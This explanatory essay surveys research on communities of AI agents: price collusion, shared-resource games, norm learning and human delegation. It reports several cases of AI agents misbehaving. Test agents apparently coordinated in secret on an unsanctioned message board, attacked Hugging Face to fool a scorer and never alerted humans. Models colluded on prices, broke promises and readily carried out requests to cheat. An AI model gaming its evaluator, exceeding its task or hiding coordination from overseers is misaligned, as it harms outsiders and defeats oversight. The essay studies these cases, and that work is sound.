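Language models can arrive at high prices without a period of trial and error in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went, and the researchers found that concern about price wars was part of the explanation. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

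These pricing agents all served their sellers well, since the sellers earned more. A company that tested only whether its own agent was loyal and profitable would find nothing wrong.

### The case for loyal agents

Ana's and Biel's agents did badly partly because they chose without talking. Neighbours often fail to reach a bargain because bargaining takes time and may be awkward, but AI agents could exchange hundreds of offers overnight. An agreement to help each other would give each principal 3 instead of 1, so even perfectly loyal agents have a reason to seek one. Hammond and colleagues also expect that AI could find settlements people would miss, monitor agreements and act as a mediator.

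Each agent can still gain by breaking the agreement, since withholding help from an agent that helps earns 5. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

Sharing more information may not solve this either. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much information agents received in six games. With more information, welfare tended to fall, though not steadily, in games where the agents' interests conflicted, but not in games where their interests agreed. In one game, players could benefit from a common fund without paying into it, and the group did best with no information. The study used one population of language-model agents, so other agents might behave differently. Easier bargaining would help most if an institution could penalize broken promises.

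Developers could also train the same restraint into every copy of a model. Shen and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated their experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The ethics gap between teams and single agents shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about treating hospital patients for sepsis. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, although teams and single agents both behaved better than before. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Training single agents better can therefore improve teams, but developers still have to test the teams.

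Copies of one model may have another advantage. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a close copy of itself should treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. If Ana's and Biel's agents always chose alike, each agent would earn 3 by helping and 1 by withholding. On this reasoning, helping is better whenever the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Other theorists object that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that withholding earns more whatever the other does. The two agents would also have different instructions from their principals, which makes a match less likely. If the reasoning did work, two copies that set prices for rival shops could use it to keep prices high.

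Training every copy alike also works only for agents whose developers agree to it. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help when self-interested companies build them independently. If one company trained its agents to help and a rival sold agents that withheld help whenever it suited their users, the rival's customers would get 5 from each encounter with a helpful agent, and the helpful agent's user would get 0.

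## What have communities of AI agents done in experiments and in the world?

Ana's and Biel's agents each had two possible moves and could not talk to each other. Researchers have also studied larger groups of language-model agents that have memories, talk to each other and share resources, to find out which conventions the agents adopt and whether the group survives. Records now also exist of two much larger groups that no researcher designed as an experiment: the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

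### Agreeing on a convention

Every community has some arbitrary rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents could settle on such a rule with nobody in charge. At each step of a naming game, a program picked two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama.

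Groups running on each of the four models settled on a single letter, and so did groups of 200 agents. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no clear preference on their first choice.

The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically no different from an even split. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. After playing M and meeting Q, then playing Q and meeting M, it went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore produced more matches, and its lead grew because agents repeated what had worked.

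Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. Their results show that an agent's first choice can poorly predict what a group will do. But they found the source of the bias by studying how one agent responds to different histories. A developer could run that test without simulating a group, if she knew which histories to try.

They also added agents that always used the other letter to groups that had already agreed on one. With enough of these agents, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2, whereas earlier experiments with people had pointed to a threshold of about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their letter even without these added agents.

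Settling on Q harms nobody, so the game can't show whether agents would adopt a harmful convention as easily. In uHelp, a convention about whether "probably" counts as a promise would affect who gets help.

### Sharing a fishery

Conventions help agents whose interests agree. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead studies a social dilemma, using a simulation called GovSim. In its main scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Together, the agents can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they take 60 tons from a full lake, 40 remain and the next month starts with 80. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the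 same arithmetic.

A group survives if its resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, surviving in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus survived in 46.7%, and most of the smaller models never survived. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to establish cooperation, survival fell to 33.3%. In at least one run, however, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

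Groups did better when their instructions made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning. But the added sentence, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes, also told the agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving them a number they had failed to work out.

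These models are now old. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and left the game for good if its catch and savings fell short. In half of the main runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced whatever passed. For each case, the table shows how often, out of 40 runs, a group lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving.

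| Fish available | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few for five in later rounds | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the first row could be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results also can't be compared directly with GovSim's, because the agents here needed to eat. On a measure closer to GovSim's, which requires only that the fishery lasts and at least one agent remains, groups of the newer models without laws succeeded 72.5% of the time when fish were plentiful, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4o. More than a quarter of the groups still failed, even though the lake could yield 50 units a round and they needed only 35.

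More capable models won't necessarily close this gap. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it.

### Voting on who must leave

In the last row of the table, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round. Five agents need 35 units and four need 28, so expelling one member would reduce the group's needs to what the lake yields. The agents understood this well enough to propose it often. Across the main runs, 16.9% of all proposals would have expelled a member named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those expulsion proposals passed.

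Rehm then asked agents to vote on fixed versions of one such law. Agents cast 8% of their votes in favour when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, though most could describe the removal in their own words. In a related test, adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, they give little evidence that the agents have a settled view about sacrifice.

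Two changes each raised success in the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. One let the agents reason at length, and all 11 successful groups expelled members. The other gave the group a reserve of 100 units, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept everyone by sharing the reserve. The two changes score the same because the measure counts starvation as a failure but not expulsion, though a community that cared about keeping its members would judge them very differently.

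### Changing how common a value is

Unlike these experiments, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set out to vary what the agents valued. Its simulated community, CIVA, has 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, who work in three factories and divide each factory's output equally among its workers. A resident needs about one unit of resources a day and dies without it. Residents can also explore, send messages, give resources away, attack one another or raise new residents. By the paper's formula, 25 residents spread evenly across the factories would produce about 17 units a day, so the community starts with a shortage.

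The researchers used text in the agents' prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten values at a time, without giving the agents roles or personalities. They checked with questionnaires that the agents' stated values had shifted. They then varied how many residents received the text, from none to all. Their main measure was the average population over the run, relative to the starting population.

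The population soon collapsed when every resident placed less value on benevolence or security. Placing more value on power or stimulation kept it low, while changing the value placed on conformity made almost no difference. In some cases the population changed abruptly rather than in proportion to the number of residents affected. This happened once about a quarter of residents (six of 25) valued benevolence less, or once about three quarters valued power more.

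Zhang and colleagues also estimated how large a loss the community could recover from by measuring the gap between the population at which numbers hold steady and the lower point below which the community tends to die out. The gap was 19 residents in the unaltered community and 5.4 when benevolence was weak. The unaltered community could therefore recover from a crisis that killed six residents, while the one with weak benevolence would probably die out.

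Which values seem good for the community depends on the measure. Weakening tradition raised the population, but strengthening it increased cooperation and made resources more equal. Strengthening benevolence also did both, but slightly reduced output per resident.

A model whose prompt plays down benevolence will probably help less, so the link between benevolence and survival is partly built into the prompts. The abrupt change at a quarter of residents is more informative because the prompts didn't specify it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts produce temporary leanings rather than lasting values, and that a prompt aimed at one value may shift others. They also note that a harsh world with few institutions makes benevolence unusually important. Tests with a Mistral model gave similar patterns, but the exact thresholds vary between models.

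GPT-5 labelled the behaviour in the agents' logs. Strengthening the value of power went with more betrayal, as one might expect, but also with somewhat more cooperation. Strengthening benevolence went with more flattery. GPT-5 may miss the same things as GPT-4o, so these labels are less reliable than the population counts.

### Markets with agents on both sides

The pricing experiments described earlier concentrated on sellers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents act for customers as well as businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, and may negotiate before completing a sale. The simulation uses invented customers and businesses to measure how much the trades benefit people and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

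The simulation's results cover both sides of a deal. If two businesses' agents kept prices high together, the results would show the customers' loss as well as the businesses' profit. The software is open source, so others can repeat a test as models change. However, the simulated customers have only the preferences their designers wrote down, so the simulation can't show whether real customers would prefer to buy from a neighbour or to have no agent bargaining for them at all.

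### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

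Some of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, they found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check.

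One agent with a large budget did much of the organising. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its work on. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received assignments that originated with it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds, and asked it to keep its promise. The delaying agent reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, and it appears to have done so.

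The agents also developed conventions. One set up a personal mailbox that nobody used, but when another did the same about five hours later, the practice spread. Agents claimed ownership of shared work, asked others to hold off, and vetoed plans. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. In a different case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and then went ahead.

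The veto shows that agents could recognise an ethical limit and enforce it on one another, but they did so during a much more serious offence. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One explained that it continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused or limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

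Pressure from other agents only partly explained why agents joined. Most had their own motive, and the board gave them the means to act on it and other agents to act with. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. By this classification, 97 joined for information about the scorer or access to it, 25 because another agent had assigned them to, and 21 to help peers.

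This community was successful by the standards of the fishery experiments. Its members shared what they knew, seldom tried to live off others' work, and sometimes gave up their own success for the group. These habits also made the community more dangerous to outsiders. Training the agents to give more weight to the group's welfare could have increased that danger, unless they counted outsiders such as Hugging Face as part of the group.

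The figures for the size of the incident are firmer than those for motives. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they caught making errors. About 5% of the attackers ran on that model and the rest on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so the incident provides little evidence about how groups running on a mix of models would behave. The records covered only agents that had used the board, which leaves out the great majority of those OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues report one researcher's statement that the agents had received some training in collaboration, but did not investigate whether this contributed to the incident.

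### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities, as people do on Reddit. By the site's own count, it had over 2.8 million agents, as shown in a screenshot of its front page in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of these agents also work as personal assistants or write code for someone, so Moltbook is closer than a laboratory to a world where agents with different principals meet.

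Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. They found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms on others, including across community boundaries. Attention was very unequal, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes, according to research that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarises.

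It is hard to know who was responsible for this behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with no human users in the loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" in its title. Wiz reported that an exposed database revealed millions of API keys, which agents use to connect to the site. Even without stolen keys, an owner can tell an agent what to post. An agent that scolds another for breaking a norm may be acting on its experience of the community, following its owner's instructions, or repeating the manners of human forums in its training data.

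*Let There Be Claws* (2026) therefore urges caution in interpreting the site's networks, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social or only imitates social behavior. An agent that imitates a norm enforcer still affects the agents it scolds, so for some purposes the difference matters little. But it matters a great deal for predicting what the agents would do under a norm that no human forum has.

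### Would other communities behave the same way?

Copies of one model share training data and habits, which may make agreement easier. During the Hugging Face incident, agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have implicitly shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This similarity also makes agreement among hundreds of copies much weaker evidence that a plan is sound than agreement among hundreds of people who thought about it separately.

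uHelp's members would probably choose agents from several companies. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed pairs of models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which members must contribute enough between them to avoid a likely loss for everyone. The results depended heavily on the pairing. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 scored 100% however the researchers divided the seats, while groups of the same Gemini model and Qwen3-235B averaged 9%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 23% when Claude had one seat to 100% when it had five. A test of each model among its own copies would not have predicted how every pair got on.

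Nobody has shown that a group of five agents that manages its fishery well would still do so with a thousand members. Five agents can all talk to one another, and a bad harvest by one of them is obvious. Among 1,200 agents on a message board, one organiser reached many others through intermediaries, and the conventions kept changing for days. The naming game worked with 200 agents, but it had no leaders, no conversation and no conflict of interest.

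The agents may also recognise the test. Overfished lakes and overgrazed pastures are textbook social dilemmas, and language models' training data probably includes many accounts of how they end. A model could do well in the fishery because the scenario is familiar, then overuse a shared budget at work, where the problem looks different. Someone planning to let AI agents into uHelp would learn more from a trial with the models, instructions and mix of members she expects, including a few agents that volunteer for everything and withdraw before the deadline.

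## How do AI agents change what the people around them do?

If AI agents joined uHelp, its human members might behave differently. Biel might let his agent do things he would be ashamed to do himself. Ana might be less generous to a neighbour if a program spoke for him. Osman and d'Inverno ask the wider question of what behaviour a system enables in others, which covers such changes. Experiments with people provide evidence on several of them.

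### Letting a machine report for you

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty called the die-roll task. A participant rolls a die ten times in private and reports the number after each roll. She earns one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents, so she can earn more by reporting higher numbers than she rolled.

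In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report for themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks training data in which the reports are accurate, sometimes too high, or always 6 | About 50% |
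| A machine with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they want to see themselves as honest, and that a vague goal lets them profit without giving up this self-image. Turning a dial towards profit doesn't require them to spell out a lie, as writing a rule that turns a 1 into a 6 does, so they can tell themselves that the machine decided how to make the money. Confusion about the machines is unlikely to explain the results, because most people in a separate check correctly predicted what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, and relabelling the dial made no difference.

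Self-image may not fully explain the results, though. Honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected because such rules leave no room for excuses. Participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions were also inconclusive.

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines for more of it. But the AI agents were much more likely to obey. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about tax, although they earned more by complying. If 15 out of 100 people ask for full cheating,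 as in this experiment, human agents would carry out about four to six of those requests and the models about 14.

In the tax task, participants earned money and declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. The best remedy in both tasks was a sentence added to the user's instructions that explicitly banned misreporting, but a developer would need to write such a ban for every task. General reminders about honesty were less effective. All four models are now old, so current ones may refuse more often, although the newer models in the study were harder to restrain than GPT-4.

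A vague instruction to an AI tool can lead to a specific lie. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, a writing tool that turned users' general guidance into reviews containing detailed false claims. Similarly, in uHelp, a setting such as "get me as much help as possible" could lead Biel's agent to volunteer for everything and withdraw before each deadline. Biel would benefit from this trick without having asked for it, and he might prefer not to know about it.

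### Bots that help people coordinate

Machines can also help people coordinate. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game. Each player held one position in a network of 20 and chose green, orange or purple for it. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two linked positions had the same colour, and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner. Players could see only their neighbours' colours.

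Groups often got stuck when every player had picked the colour that clashed least with her neighbours' colours, but a clash remained somewhere. No single player could reduce the number of clashes by changing colour, so someone had to make things worse temporarily before the group could make progress.

The researchers replaced three players with simple programs, or bots. When the bots held the best-connected positions and chose a random colour 10% of the time, groups solved 85% of the games, compared with 67% for people alone. The median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. Clashes between people with no link to a bot were also resolved sooner, because the bots' neighbours became more willing to experiment.

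Bots that never chose at random made the people around them more rigid, and conflicts that no player could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly did better than groups without bots, so a designer who guessed the settings would probably have achieved nothing. Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots chose at random more often, so a satisfaction survey could have led the designer to remove the useful randomness. In a further experiment with 340 people, the bots helped just as much when players knew about them.

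Players' interests don't conflict in the colouring game, but bots can also help when people are tempted to contribute less than their share. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes bots that intervened in people's choice of partners in a game where people contributed to a common good. Cooperation, which usually declines in such games, rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

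### Sharing roads with agents

People may adapt to a habit of language-model agents that nobody designed. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 20 choose between two roads in each of 40 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of travellers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Before each choice, players were told which road had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that many drivers might now switch to it.

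Groups of only people stayed close to an even split and averaged 61.8 minutes. The AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini, almost always avoided the recommended road and often gave the reason that others would crowd it. In mixed groups, people gradually learnt to take the recommended road. With 15 agents, the share of people who took it rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

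| AI agents among 20 travellers | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40. Any single agent could cut its time to 44 minutes by switching, but the agents rarely did. The people knew that some players were AI but not which ones or how many, and on average they guessed 63% when the true share was 25%. They tended to leave a road after a slow trip and stay after a fast one. They may have learnt from their travel times, or some may have worked out what the agents were doing and taken advantage of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

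A traffic authority that looked only at the average trip time in the group with ten agents, 61.9 minutes, would see no problem, even though the agents' trips were already nine minutes longer than the people's. If the agents had principals, the delays would fall on them, but the agents in this game represented nobody. The prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road. In groups made up only of agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also tended to avoid the recommended road but did not settle permanently on the other one.

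### Knowing that a partner is an AI

People often treat machines less generously than they treat each other, which researchers call the *machine penalty*. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) summarises an experiment in which people behaved less prosocially in a range of two-player games when they were told that the other player was GPT.

Conversation may remove this penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Those who played against the model cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap was no longer statistically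 clear by the last three games. The study had no human pairs who played without talking, so it can't show whether people cooperate less with a silent AI than with a silent person.

People also cooperated differently with the AI. When they could talk every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against another person but unconditional cooperation against the AI. This was safe because GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and was rarely the first to stop. Unconditional cooperation would leave people open to exploitation by an agent with other instructions. Anwar and Georgalos caution that cooperation broke down too rarely to distinguish the two strategies clearly.

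The penalty can also disappear when people have no way to direct it at the AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed groups of three people and a scripted bot that shared a common fund. They told some groups the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. Players saw only the group's total contribution. Players gave about the same under either label, and based on a statistical test, any difference was below 5 of the 100 tokens each player received per round. Players mostly responded to what the group had given in the previous round.

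In bargaining, by contrast, people can choose whom to favour. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two could close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". About 71% of the gap in earnings came from worse terms, and the rest came from being left out of deals. A community that checked only whether AI agents were included in deals would therefore miss most of the disadvantage.

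The gap was almost as large when the instructions said that the AI acted on behalf of a person. Ana could therefore lose out simply because a program bargained for her, even if it did so exactly as she would have. A real agent might make up the loss by bargaining better than she does, but this experiment couldn't test that.

### Agents that bargain for people

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested real AI assistance by having 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players. In one game, an AI advisor suggested trades. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own proposals. In a third, players could let an AI delegate trade for them.

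Of the advisor, the coach and the delegate, only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's combined gains. Players who traded by themselves also gained 21.6% more when others used the delegate, because it proposed trades that were good for both sides. The AI's proposals were better than people's in all three games, but players often changed or ignored the suggestions of the advisor and the coach. Even so, 44% of participants liked the advisor best, and only 19% preferred the delegate. They may have valued control for its own sake, which the trading score doesn't measure.

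Everyone in that experiment had access to the same model, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), some people had weaker agents than others. Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then bargained over the employees' belongings for a week without consulting them. The company ran four copies of the market but told participants that only one would count. In the one that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

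In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

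Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. But $38 looks like a reasonable price for a broken bike to a seller who doesn't know what a better agent would have got, and outside an experiment nobody would tell her.

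In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or sales. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics did affect how well their agents performed. The experiment's participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents. If better agents also get better prices elsewhere, people who can afford them would gain partly at their neighbours' expense, and a rule against lying or breaking promises would not prevent it.

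### Who is responsible for the change?

Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the dial at random, so those who used it were probably no less honest than those who reported for themselves. The gap between 15% and 95% must therefore come from the task, including the interface that the designers chose. A developer might still blame the users, who turned the dial towards profit because they wanted the money. The users are responsible for that choice, but this doesn't excuse the designers for making dishonesty so easy.

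Checking the agent's own actions against a list of rules would miss this. It would also have favoured the wrong bots in the colouring game, where bots that always made the locally sensible choice helped less than bots that sometimes made a pointless one. Judging such a system requires comparing what people do with and without it, and looking separately at those who use it and those who don't.

### Short experiments and lasting communities

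Most of these studies lasted less than an hour and involved strangers playing for small sums. Neighbours have reputations to protect, so Biel might be less likely to cheat if Ana could find out what he had told his agent. Neighbours could also learn habits that don't show up in a short experiment. In the road game, people's behaviour changed considerably over 40 rounds, while the penalty for an AI label stayed about the same over ten rounds of bargaining.

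Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the experiments. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating in the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. This shows that people who cheat in the task also tend to cheat elsewhere, but not that a profit dial would make an honest person cheat. Anwar and Georgalos cite evidence from professional tennis that AI oversight changes how people make decisions, and research in which playing with bots affected how people later treated each other. Mutzner and colleagues tested for a similar effect by having participants play one more game with a member of their group, and found that the AI label made no difference.

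Project Deal came closest to an existing community, because its participants were colleagues who traded their own belongings and would keep working together. It lasted a week, and the agents did all the bargaining, so it offers little evidence of how the colleagues would treat one another after a year of letting agents bargain for them.

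## Can AI agents learn and keep a community's norms?

Biel can tell his agent to accept jobs that fit into his week, but he can't list everything his neighbours will expect of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such gaps are unavoidable. They compare giving an AI system an objective to writing a contract. Economists have long held that complete contracts are usually impossible, because the parties can't foresee every event and a court couldn't verify some of the things they care about.

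### How people fill the gaps

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A worker paid the same way walks around the vase, because she expects that people would blame her for breaking it and that her employer might dock her pay or fire her. Lawyers say that her contract contains *implied terms*, which come from the surrounding law and customs.

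Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to draw on the same outside source. A general instruction to avoid breaking things wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold supplies for trauma patients, nobody will mind if the vase breaks, unless the patients consider it sacred.

The worker also has something to lose, such as her wages or reputation, and she may feel ashamed. A robot has none of these concerns, so its designers have to give it both a way to predict what the community would condemn and a reason to avoid it.

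### Shared judgements

In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025), who studies law and economics, has since criticised training a model on people's collected preferences or on a document that states them. She argues that groups work out together which conduct is acceptable, and that these shared judgements shape what each person wants. Someone new to a community could work out its rules by watching how people behave. Hadfield calls this ability *normative competence*, and she wants AI systems to have it instead of a stored list of norms.

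A listener asked whether developers could extract the shared rules from individuals, since each person has a model of them. Hadfield agreed that people have such models but said the rules keep changing, as they did for mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, so an agent has to keep observing them.

Private values and shared judgements can differ. Most uHelp members might see no harm in cancelling on the morning of a job, yet each might expect the others to be annoyed. An agent trained on their private views would cancel freely and get its principal bad ratings. But those views are also useful, because they show that the members could drop the norm and most of them wouldn't mind. An agent that only predicted disapproval would help keep the norm going.

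### Inferring norms from obedience

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer norms from what others do. The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Possible norms include staying away from apples in another agent's territory and compensating the agent that cleans the river.

A newcomer starts with 68 candidate rules and gives each a low probability. It watches the others and, for each rule, works out how likely their actions would be if they wanted apples but also obeyed that rule. It then uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of rules that fit what it sees. Once a rule is probable enough, the newcomer obeys it too, because its designers built in a penalty for breaking rules it believes the others follow.

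Suppose an AI agent joins uHelp and gives a probability of 0.05 to the rule "Members don't send requests on Sundays". One Sunday, it sees that Carla has two appointments that clash, but she sends no request. Say that a member in her position would hold back 90% of the time if the rule existed and 50% of the time if it didn't. The new probability is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.045 ÷ 0.52 = 0.087

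Each further case like this multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. After ten cases the probability is 0.949, and the eleventh raises it above 0.95, the level at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learnt. One Sunday request multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which cancels nearly three cases of restraint. If nobody needs help on a Sunday, the agent gets no evidence about the rule.

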